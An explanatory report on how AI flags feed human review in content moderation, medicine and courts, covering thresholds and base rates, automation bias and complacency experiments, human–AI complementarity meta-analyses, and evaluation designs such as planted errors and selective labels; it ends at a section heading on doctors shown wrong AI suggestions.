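# AI Flags in Human Review: Automation Bias, Triage and the Division of Labour between Reviewer and Model

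## How AI flags enter human review and how reviewers go wrong

In AI-assisted review, a model looks at cases first and people check some or all of what it finds. Hospitals, insurers, newsrooms, child-welfare agencies and social media companies work this way. For example, when someone uploads a photo to a social platform, a model gives the post a score that estimates how likely it is to break the platform's rules. Depending on the score, a moderator may or may not see the post. The reviewer is the person who checks and decides the cases that do arrive. Researchers want to know how many errors get past both the model and the reviewer, and why reviewers follow a model that is plainly wrong or ignore one that is right.

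Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes how Facebook and Instagram process posts. A model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech. Separate software uses that prediction to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a review team. A flag is any model output that marks a case, or part of one, for a person's attention. The threshold is the score above which the software flags a case or handles it without a person. A platform can set more than one threshold, such as a high one for deletion and a lower one for review, in which case nobody reviews posts that score below the lower one.

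People review a shrinking share of this traffic. According to company figures reported by Global Dating Insights, TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. At Meta, AI handled half of all review tasks by June 2026, and the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). That target covers only specific content formats, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that people still write the policies, make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and make legally required reports to law enforcement.

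Meta and some of its employees disagree about whether the change has improved moderation. Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the systems misread nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Both accounts could be true, since average performance over billions of posts can improve while moderation in a less widely used language gets worse.

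### What a threshold does to 100,000 posts

Suppose people upload 100,000 posts in a day and 1,000 of them (1%) break the rules. The model's sensitivity, the share of violations it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of harmless posts it correctly leaves alone, is 95%, so its false-positive rate is 5%. The model therefore flags 900 of the 1,000 violations and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless posts. Reviewers receive a queue of 5,850 flags, of which 900, or about 15%, are correct. This share is the positive predictive value. The 100 violations the model missed never enter the queue.

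The wrong flags pile up because there are so many harmless posts to be wrong about. With a base rate p (the share of cases that are truly violations), sensitivity s and specificity c, the positive predictive value is

PPV = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)·(1 − p))

and it falls quickly as p falls, even if the model stays exactly as good as it was. Raising the threshold pushes the other way, at a cost in misses. The first row below is the example just given. In the second, the platform has raised the threshold, and the sensitivity and false-positive rate in that row are invented for illustration. The third keeps the original model and makes violations ten times rarer.

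| Per 100,000 posts | Violations | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Violations nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 1%, sensitivity 90%, false-positive rate 5% | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 100 |
| Base rate 1%, sensitivity 70%, false-positive rate 1% | 1,000 | 700 | 990 | 41% | 300 |
| Base rate 0.1%, sensitivity 90%, false-positive rate 5% | 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 2% | 10 |

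The third row is the closest to life. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and of violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21%. (Meta counts views rather than posts, so the match with the table is rough.)

A queue in which 98 of 100 flags are wrong would be useless as a basis for deletion, and platforms' deletion thresholds are evidently far stricter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gives the share of removals that were correct as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. To reach 90% at a base rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, a model could wrongly flag only ten of 99,900 harmless posts, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. A platform could reach the same figure more easily by raising the threshold and letting more violations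 through. An outsider who knows only the share of removals that were correct, such as TikTok's 97.6%, can't tell which of the two a platform has done. The European Commission's *DSA brings transparency* explains that EU law makes platforms report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. But an error rate calculated from removals alone would leave out every violation the model missed, and counting those requires sampling the posts it left alone.

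Meta's engineers use an image of a false public health headline to show why no single matching threshold works for everything. One user posts a screenshot of the image with a computer's menu bar along the top, which the software should treat as the same image. Another posts a version with two words changed, which makes the headline true. Software that accepts loose matches deletes both posts, while software that requires close matches may miss the screenshot. A human reviewer can tell the two apart at a glance, but only if the posts are sent for review.

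If reviewers wrongly dismiss a tenth of the 900 true flags in the first row of the table, they uphold 810. The whole process then catches only 81% of the violations, although model and reviewer each have a sensitivity of 90%. When a case has to pass both detectors, the sensitivities multiply: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In return, the platform makes fewer wrong removals. If reviewers mistakenly uphold 5% of the wrong flags, they take down about 250 harmless posts instead of 4,950.

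The same two detectors catch more violations when they work in parallel. A person reads all 100,000 posts without seeing the model's output, and the platform acts on a post if either the person or the model flags it. A violation then escapes only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, that happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases, so the pair catches 99%. However, at half a minute per post, reading every post takes 833 hours, compared with about 49 for the flagged queue alone. Wrong removals also rise, to nearly 10% of harmless posts if the person has the same 5% false-positive rate as the model.

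The 99% figure assumes that the person's errors are independent of the model's, and they may not be. The person may misread an ironic caption or a new slang term for a drug for the same reason the model did. If the person misses half of the 100 violations that the model missed, the pair catches 95%.

### Five places to put the reviewer

Most workflows fall between those two sums, and where they fall depends on which of the model's errors a person can correct.

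The most common arrangement is a filter, in which the model hides the low-score cases and the reviewer works through the rest, as in the 81% calculation. Reviewers can reject wrong flags, but they never see the cases the model misses, so however skilled or careful they are, the process can't be more sensitive than the model. Filters can also apply to user complaints. Where Meta's technology is able to analyse a reported post, the company lets the software decide by itself whether to act. Users can appeal if the software wrongly deletes their post, but there is often no one to appeal when it wrongly leaves a violation up.

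In a ranked queue, the model orders the cases without removing any, and reviewers start at the top. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) describes an order based on the potential for harm offline, as with posts about terrorism or suicide, and on how many people a violating post could reach. Before the company ranked its queue this way, reviewers spent too much of their time on mild or harmless posts. In principle, reviewers can correct any error the model makes, since every case is somewhere in the list. But if there are 5,850 cases and the staff get through 2,000 before the next day's posts arrive, they don't see number 4,000, just as if a filter had removed it. Staffing therefore sets the threshold, and one advantage over the filter is that a manager can add a shift to get further down the list.

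With prompts, by contrast, the reviewer reads everything while the model marks cases, or spots within a case. The reviewer can dismiss a wrong prompt and catch something the model didn't mark. In theory, this is close to the 99% arrangement. But it works only if reviewers look at the unmarked material as carefully as they would have without the model, and the flight experiments described below test this condition.

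In a second check, the reviewer decides before seeing the model's view, and a disagreement reopens the case. Because the model can't influence the first judgement, the reviewer's errors and the model's are as close to independent as they are likely to get, and reviewers mainly correct their own slips. The organisation pays for a full human reading each time. Software can also give the second opinion just before a platform acts. Meta announced in January 2025 that it had begun using large language models this way on some content, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. A check at that point can stop a wrong removal, but it can't catch a post that should be removed if nobody has proposed removing it.

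Last, the model may recommend a decision on the whole case, which a person then signs off or overrides (an override is any decision that goes against the model's output). The reviewer can formally correct everything, but how much they do correct depends on whether they see the evidence behind the recommendation and have time to read it. Their signature doesn't show how long they spent reading.

### Automation bias

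People make different errors when a machine is present, but all of these sums use a fixed error rate for the reviewer. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, so that the reviewer repeats its errors. It leads to omission errors, where the reviewer misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where the reviewer acts on a wrong flag or suggestion.

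*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the experiment that measured both, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty undergraduates used a simplified flight simulator for eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, for 100 events in all. Half the students worked from the instruments alone. The other half also had an automated aid that announced events on the screen and recommended what to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but the instruments never did.

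On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students working without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six events (3%), while students with the aid missed 2.44 (41%). The scoring was lenient, because pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times (65%). Only one student never followed these recommendations, and nearly a quarter followed them every time.

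The aid still improved performance overall. On the 88 events where it was right, students who had it responded correctly to 83, against 72 for those without it. Over all 100 events, the aided group scored 88.7 and the unaided group 83.7. The often-repeated finding that people did better without the aid therefore holds only for the events on which it failed. The aid itself was right 88% of the time, so the students who used it were almost exactly as accurate as it was, even though they had perfect instruments in front of them and a warning about the aid. They fell short of complementarity, where person and machine together do better than either alone.

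Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which professional pilots, not students, flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them that an engine fire has five indicators besides the computer's warning. During the flight the computer gave a false fire warning, and nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down. The same pilots wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the computer's message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

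Skitka offered several explanations. Checking takes effort, and people save effort where they can. People also work less hard when they share a task, and they seem to treat a computer as someone to share it with. Finally, they defer to authority, which a computer can seem to have. Her data give some support to the second explanation, since students who felt that the aid had taken responsibility off them made more errors of both kinds. Overconfidence in the machine fits less well, because the students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

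A follow-up experiment in the same NASA report bears on the assumption that two reviewers make errors independently. Skitka's team tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, each made up of a pilot and a co-pilot who were both told to watch for events. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unprompted events, or about 31%. If two people each miss 31% of events independently, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time, but the pairs did no better than the students working alone. The comparison is imperfect because the co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems and only the pilot could press the buttons. Still, an organisation that adds a second reviewer to the same flags should not expect the miss rate to fall as far as independence would predict.

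The team also tried other remedies. Putting the word "Verify" next to each prompt had no effect, nor did telling participants that they must verify. Explaining what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them, reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

That result bears on Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which obliges providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. They object that the duty falls on the company that supplies the system, while the bias arises at the organisation that uses it, which has its own workloads and routines. Skitka's experiment also suggests that awareness may help reviewers reject wrong flags but do little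 to help them notice problems the system failed to flag, though one experiment with undergraduates is weak evidence for a general rule. Later research does not point to an easy substitute for awareness. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations of a model's output often fail to make decisions more accurate, and that getting people to put more effort into checking looks more promising.

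### Complacency and under-reliance

Complacency is watching a machine less closely than its failures warrant because it usually works. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions on a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed high or stayed low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

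After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than participants whose routine kept changing in reliability. This is a little surprising, because the constant group included people with a poor routine as well as people with a good one. The steadiness seems to have made them less alert. In a further condition, participants who had nothing to do except monitor the routine caught failures very efficiently, whatever its reliability.

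Romeo and Conti link over-reliance to mental load in general, and report that it occurs even when people have only one task, particularly when the machine's answer is hard to check. A moderator can see in a second whether a photo contains nudity, but working out whether an online shop is a scam takes longer, so the moderator is more tempted to accept the flag.

Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are separate things, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* draws a distinction that is more useful for designing a workflow. In weak automation bias, people follow the machine without checking easily available contrary evidence, which is much like complacency. In strong automation bias, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. Putting the evidence on the same screen as the flag may help with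 weak automation bias, but it can't do much for reviewers who have already read the evidence.

Under-reliance is the opposite failure: rejecting or ignoring model output that is right. Romeo and Conti treat both failures as miscalibrated trust, meaning trust that does not match the system's actual accuracy. If only 15% of the flags in a moderator's queue are right, the moderator correctly dismisses 85 of every 100. This experience builds a habit of dismissing flags, and the moderator will dismiss some of the 15 good ones too. The 90 violations a day that reviewers dismissed in the earlier calculation, a tenth of the true flags, are an example of under-reliance. When a platform lowers its threshold to catch more violations, it strengthens this habit, and wrongful dismissals can cancel part of the gain.

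### Why reviewers miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it can occur without laziness or misplaced trust.

Reviewers miss more violations when violations are rare, partly because it is sensible to guess that a doubtful post is harmless. Suppose a post has features that are 20 times as common among violations as among harmless posts. If half of all posts are violations, the odds that this one is a violation are 20 to 1, and any reviewer would judge it to be one. If 1% are, the odds start at 1 to 99, the same evidence raises them to 20 to 99, and the post still has an 83% chance of being harmless. A reviewer who goes by what is more likely will let it pass. They will be right most of the time but miss nearly every violation that is not blatant. Reviewers also learn from experience how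 long a search is worth continuing, so after several hundred clean posts in a row, they give up on each one sooner.

Flags make this worse among the unflagged posts, the one place where the process depends on the reviewer to find violations. In the worked example, about one in six or seven flagged posts is a violation, but the 94,150 unflagged posts contain only 100 violations, or one in about 940. Without the model, the same reviewer would have met one in 100.

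Suppose that reviewers read the whole stream with prompts on the screen and miss 41% of the unprompted violations, the rate at which Skitka's students missed unprompted events. They would find 59 of the 100 violations that the model overlooked. If they still dismissed a tenth of the 900 true flags, they would catch 810 + 59 = 869 violations in total, fewer than the 900 that the model flagged on its own. The reviewers would spare thousands of harmless posts from removal, which may well justify the review, but they would dismiss 90 violations that the model had caught and find only 59 that it had missed.

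## How studies test whether reviewer and model together beat either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people tried to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. People working alone classified 55% correctly, little better than chance. A model alone reached 73%, and people who saw the model's answer before deciding reached 69%. Seeing the model's answer made people 14 percentage points more accurate, but a travel site with these results would gain another four points by using the model alone.

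Augmentation means that people do better with the model than without it, while complementarity also requires people with the model to do better than the model alone. People often take evidence for one as evidence for the other. Where the law or professional ethics require a person to decide, augmentation is the comparison that matters, because the model alone isn't an option. An organisation that is free to choose, and pays for both a model and reviewers, presumably hopes for complementarity. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* quotes Vaccaro as saying that many organisations overestimate the systems they already have, and recommends randomised experiments to compare people alone, the model alone and the two together.

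### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. Many tested several versions of a system or used several performance measures, so the experiments yielded 370 results.

The researchers put accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely the scores spread), with a correction for small samples. Compared with people alone, the teams scored g = 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people. Compared with whichever party did better alone, the teams scored −0.23, or roughly the 41st percentile of the better party's scores. The 95% confidence interval runs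 from −0.39 to −0.07, so the average loss is unlikely to be due to chance. But results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any single workflow.

Whether the team beat both depended largely on who was more accurate alone. When people were more accurate than the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The fake-review experiment was also run with photographs of birds, using the same interface and a model with the same 73% accuracy. People alone scored 81% on the birds, and people with the model scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, but part of the pattern follows from arithmetic, as the knee scans below illustrate. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the teams, because whichever of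 the person or the AI scored higher in a given sample may have been partly lucky, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of half a standard deviation.

Most of this evidence concerns work that resembles checking flags, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Tasks with a fixed set of answers showed a loss (−0.27), while tasks such as writing or drawing showed a gain (0.19) too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Adding explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job, which is too few to say whether that works better.

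Most of the models in these experiments were classifiers that predate the current generation of language models, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The best evidence on newer systems comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which the same team repeated its analysis in October 2026 for generative AI, with an almost entirely new set of studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the teams again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. A model from a different developer rechecked the figures from 30 papers, a small sample, and found no errors.

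So the general pattern has held despite a change of technology. The confidence intervals for the two losses overlap, so we can't conclude that the problem has grown. The result for a particular task is less likely to last. A new model may beat reviewers at a task where they beat the old one, and the 2024 results suggest that a team that used to beat both could then do worse than the model alone. A hospital that found its reviewers and 2021 software did better together than either did alone should test again after an upgrade.

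*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its model, people treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same evidence. Suppose a blood test makes a disease four times as likely as not, and the AI recommends treatment because of that same test. A doctor who counts the recommendation as a second, equally strong piece of evidence multiplies the odds to 16 to 1 and becomes 94% sure, when she should be 80% sure. A weak AI can therefore make a doctor's decisions worse. If people keep making this mistake as the AI improves, it eventually becomes best to use the AI alone.

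That conclusion holds only if people don't learn to use the AI better and average performance is the right goal. Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping people who lower average accuracy may still be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very serious errors. Their 2026 update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they call that analysis exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways.

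### Settling disagreements

An average over experiments doesn't show where a team gains or loses. To find out, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, record whether each of three answers was right: the person's initial answer, the model's answer and the final decision. With two possible answers per case, this gives eight combinations. The table shows how often each occurred in two of their seven medical datasets.

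| Person at first | Model | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 947 | 6,464 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 540 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 827 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 173 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 245 |

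Suppose the final decision keeps the shared answer whenever the person and the model agree. The team can then do better or worse than either alone only where they disagree. It beats the model when the person's right overrides outnumber the wrong ones, and it beats the unaided person when right switches to the model's answer outnumber wrong ones. Complementarity holds exactly when both conditions are met.

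In the knee study, 12 radiologists classified lesions with help from a simulated AI. The radiologists' initial answers were right 76% of the time, the model's answers 80%, and the radiologists' final answers 77%. The radiologists switched to the model's answer correctly 46 times and incorrectly 21 times, so the model improved their accuracy. But they overrode it correctly 202 times and incorrectly 238 times, so the model alone would have been more accurate than the two together.

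In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 video clips with a real AI tool. Their initial diagnoses were right 77% of the time, the model's 73%, and their final diagnoses 80%. Right overrides outnumbered wrong ones by 954 to 251, and right switches outnumbered wrong ones by 827 to 540. The strict condition about shared answers doesn't hold here, because the endoscopists abandoned an answer they shared with the model 418 times, moving to the right answer in 245 cases and the wrong one in 173. Campagner and colleagues prove that complementarity still follows if abandoning shared answers helps at least as often as it hurts. More generally, complementarity requires that the net gain from overrides and the net gain from switches each exceed any net loss from abandoning shared answers.

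Three of the seven datasets showed complementarity, although people did better with assistance than without it in all seven. People were at least slightly more accurate than the model in those three datasets and less accurate in the other four. This pattern matches the 2024 meta-analysis and is partly a matter of arithmetic. A more accurate model is right in most of its disagreements with the person, so a person who overrides it indiscriminately will be wrong more often than right. To improve on the model, the person has to be selective about which answers to override.

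Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that people in the four failed datasets relied on the model too little. When the model was right and they were wrong, they kept their answer 59% to 84% of the time, so more vigilance against the model would have made the under-reliance worse. The paper instead blames a "dominance trap", in which a strong model erodes people's willingness to correct it, but people who were right when the model was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time. The endoscopists gave up 36% of their right answers when the model disagreed, compared with 9% for the radiologists. By that measure they showed far more automation bias, yet they achieved complementarity because they also accepted 77% of the model's corrections.

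A team can also miss most of the gain available to it. At least one of the radiologist and the model was right in 95% of the knee cases, compared with 87% for the endoscopists and their model. If the radiologists had settled every disagreement correctly, their accuracy would have risen from 76% to 95%, but it rose only to 77%. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, show that under a simple statistical model of confidence, no rule for combining two answers helps if the two parties' errors overlap too much. The knee study suggests that even when errors overlap little, a team can lose most of the possible benefit.

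A study either finds complementarity or doesn't, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. The biggest gain among the seven datasets was nine percentage points, but it came from 288 decisions about a dozen spinal X-rays. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, add that this yes-or-no result leaves out how much time and effort the gain takes, and that an average gain can hide a loss for some groups of people. A reviewer and a model that both perform poorly can also achieve complementarity by doing slightly better together.

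### Tests with and without the model

In a three-arm comparison, researchers randomly assign people to work alone or with the model, and also run the model by itself on the same cases. Random assignment makes it likely that a difference between the two groups comes from the model rather than from differences in talent. When the model flags cases, the third arm takes almost no extra work, because the researchers already have the model's output. Yet only 54 of the 451 experiments behind the 2026 estimate of augmentation reported how the AI did alone.

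Specialists are expensive and vary a good deal in skill, so medical researchers often prefer a crossover reader study. Each doctor reads the same cases twice, once with the model and once without, several weeks apart. This gap, called the washout, gives them time to forget the cases. Half the doctors start with the model, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. Because each doctor serves as their own comparison, the study needs far fewer readers than one that compares separate groups. However, doctors may still remember an unusual case after the washout. They also know that their mistakes in a study can't hurt anyone, and they don't have patients waiting. Crossover studies are therefore good for measuring how much a model can help attentive readers, but less informative about its effect when doctors are tired or rushed.

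Neither design lets researchers tell whether a reviewer who agreed with the model reached the same answer independently or copied it. In a person-first sequence, the reviewer records an answer, sees the model's and then gives a final one, so researchers can see whether the reviewer changed their answer after seeing the model's. All seven of Campagner and colleagues' datasets used this sequence.

However, having people answer before they see the model's flag may change the behaviour the study measures. People tend to defend an answer they have committed to, which may be why the radiologists were so reluctant to change theirs. Skitka's students, who saw the automated advice straight away, followed it on 65% of the events where it was wrong. The tasks are too different to compare that figure directly with the radiologists' 9%, but a person-first study may not predict what happens when the flag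 comes first.

A second look may also help by itself. In the 245 colorectal cases where the endoscopist's initial answer and the model's answer were both wrong but the final decision was right, the model can't have supplied the right answer. Subtracting the 173 changes in the other direction leaves a net gain of 72 cases, a fifth of the endoscopists' total gain over their initial answers. A fair test would include a control group that reconsiders every case without seeing a model's answer.

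### Planted errors

A model good enough to use makes few errors, so a study that relies on those errors alone may have few to analyse. If a model is wrong in 2% of cases, a reader who sees 200 cases will meet about four errors. Researchers can get more errors by planting wrong outputs in known places, as Skitka's team did on 12 of 100 events. The most direct way to measure automation bias is to show the same case with a right suggestion to some reviewers and a wrong one to others, so that any systematic difference comes from the suggestion.

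Planting errors in a model's advice does not show how much harm automation bias does in practice, because that depends on how often the real model errs and what kinds of errors it makes. If the planted errors are too crude or too frequent, participants may stop trusting the model, and the study will underestimate the problem. Researchers also cannot ethically plant wrong advice in a real patient's care.

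Airports test screeners during real work with threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener is supposed to spot it. A missed picture endangers nobody, and screeners don't know when the next one will come. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, managers at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) review screeners' scores every month and send those who fall below a target for more training. The technique measures omission errors directly, and a platform could copy it by inserting known violations into its stream of unflagged posts.

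The planted images have to look real, or screeners may learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. About a third (34%) had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that appeared to pass through a shoe, or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at the airport detected 88% of planted threats. Even if they caught every unrealistic one because it looked odd, they would still have caught about 82% of the rest, so the flaws can explain only a modest part of the detection rate.

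Planted threats also change the job. Screeners see threats more often and get regular feedback, and both may make them better at finding real ones. Any improvement is good for the airport, but the researcher's score describes screening with the test in place, and screening without it may be worse.

GAO found that airports' reports of their scores on the planted images were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. The TSA also runs covert tests in which people try to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 it concluded that one programme's results were unreliable and its pass rates probably too high. It then hired a contractor to run independent tests.

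### Studies on live cases

In a paired prospective study, a person and a model both judge every case as it arrives, ideally without seeing each other's verdicts, and the organisation follows up any case that either flags. Researchers can then count what each would have caught alone. The cases are real, violations are as rare as usual, and neither the person nor the model gets an easier batch. However, nobody follows up cases that neither flags, so the study can show that the model found more violations than the person, but not what share of all violations either found. It also can't measure automation bias if the person never sees the model's output. Breast-screening researchers have used both this design and randomised trials.

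A randomised trial with real outcomes tests the workflow as people use it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024) ran one on bail decisions in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They randomly varied which cases came with a recommendation from a risk-assessment tool, and a judge made every final decision. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a large language model of the time, would have made them less accurate. Adding the AI brought no gain even though the judge was more accurate than the AI, so the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis does not always hold.

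Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on courts and found that predictive tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They distinguish how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and how it affects what judges decide. A tool can predict better than judges and still change nothing, because judges may ignore it. Only a study of judges using the tool can show whether it changes their decisions. Such a trial is slow because researchers must wait for the outcomes, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then.

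Organisations can get data more easily from their logs, which record every override. A high override rate can mean that reviewers are rejecting good advice, so it is not reliable evidence of independent judgement. The radiologists' final answers went against the model more often than the endoscopists' did (29% of cases compared with 15%), but their overrides were right less often (45% compared with 74%).

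When a decision has two possible answers, reviewers and model together are more accurate than the model alone exactly when more than half of the reviewers' overrides are right. An organisation can check this by having independent experts re-examine a random sample of overrides. The organisation can't tell from its override log whether the two together are also more accurate than the reviewers alone, because the log doesn't record what the reviewers would have decided without the model.

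The audit also gives all errors equal weight. If reviewers in the earlier moderation example dismiss 95% of the wrong flags and 10% of the true ones, about 98% of their overrides are right, but they let through 90 violations that the model caught.

### Test sets with too many positives

True cases are often so rare that researchers add extra ones to their test sets, which raises the share of flags that are correct. In the earlier moderation example, 1% of posts are violations and the model's flags are right 15% of the time. If half the posts were violations, the same model's flags would be right 95% of the time. Participants who learn to trust flags in such a test are responding sensibly to an accuracy they won't find at work. They also probably miss fewer violations than they would at work, because violations are common enough in the test to avoid the prevalence effect.

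The mix of cases can change whether a team does better than the model alone. If reviewers dismiss a tenth of the same model's true flags and uphold 5% of its wrong ones, the team has a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99.75%. When half the posts are violations, the model alone is right 92.5% of the time and the team 90.4%, so the reviewers seem to make the results worse. When 1% are violations, with the same model and reviewer behaviour, the model is right 95% of the time and the team 99.6%. Campagner and colleagues make the same point about fixed rules: requiring the person and the model to agree before raising an alarm works better when true cases are rare, and accepting an alarm from either works better when they are common.

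Accuracy is a poor measure when the cases of interest are rare, since a moderator who approves every post without looking would be right 99% of the time in this example. If a study reports sensitivity and specificity separately, readers can redo the calculation for their own mix of cases. The result will still be too optimistic if reviewers become less alert when such cases are rare.

### Missing outcomes

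To count the violations that a model missed, an organisation has to check a large random sample of unflagged cases. In the earlier example, 94,150 unflagged posts contain 100 violations. A sample of 1,000 would contain about one, with roughly a one-in-three chance of containing none. Finding about 25, which would put the estimate within roughly 20% of the truth, would mean reading about 23,500 posts. A reader who wrongly marked 5% of harmless posts as violations would report nearly 1,200 false violations alongside the 25 real ones, so the audit needs several careful readers for each doubtful post. It can reduce the reading somewhat by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where violations are likely to be more common, and weighting the results accordingly.

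When a decision prevents anyone from learning the outcome, reading more cases doesn't help. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains this problem, known as selective labels, using bail. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether they would have come back for trial.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 defendants the same risk score. Judges release 600 of them, and 60 (10%) fail to appear. An analyst who assumes the other 400 would have behaved the same way concludes that 40 of them would have failed to appear and that the judges detained 360 people needlessly. But the judges saw these people in court and may have noticed something the records leave out. If 30% of those detained, or 120 people, would have failed to appear, the analyst has underestimated the judges and made the model look too good by comparison.

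Without an assumption about the 400 defendants who were not released, the share of all 1,000 who would fail to appear could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calculates such ranges for cases where judges know more than the records show. To get a single figure, an analyst has to assume that the records include everything relevant to both the release and the outcome, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the assumption about release is rarely reasonable. If people find a certain kind of case obvious and always decide it the same way, the data will never show what would have happened under the other decision.

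Child-abuse hotlines have the same difficulty, because outcomes are known only for the calls that screeners pass on. In simulations, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that models trained on outcomes were less accurate when the training data covered only those calls. So selective labels can damage the model as well as the study that evaluates it. An organisation can avoid the problem where it is acceptable to make some decisions at random. An insurer, for instance, could investigate a random few of the claims it would normally pay without question. A court can't use this method, because it would have to release or jail people at random.

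## Doctors shown wrong AI suggestions

Researchers test how often doctors follow wrong AI advice by adding it to old scans and invented cases for which they already know the right diagnosis. Most of these experiments involve radiologists, partly because any number of them can read the same scan.

### Wrong labels and missing marks

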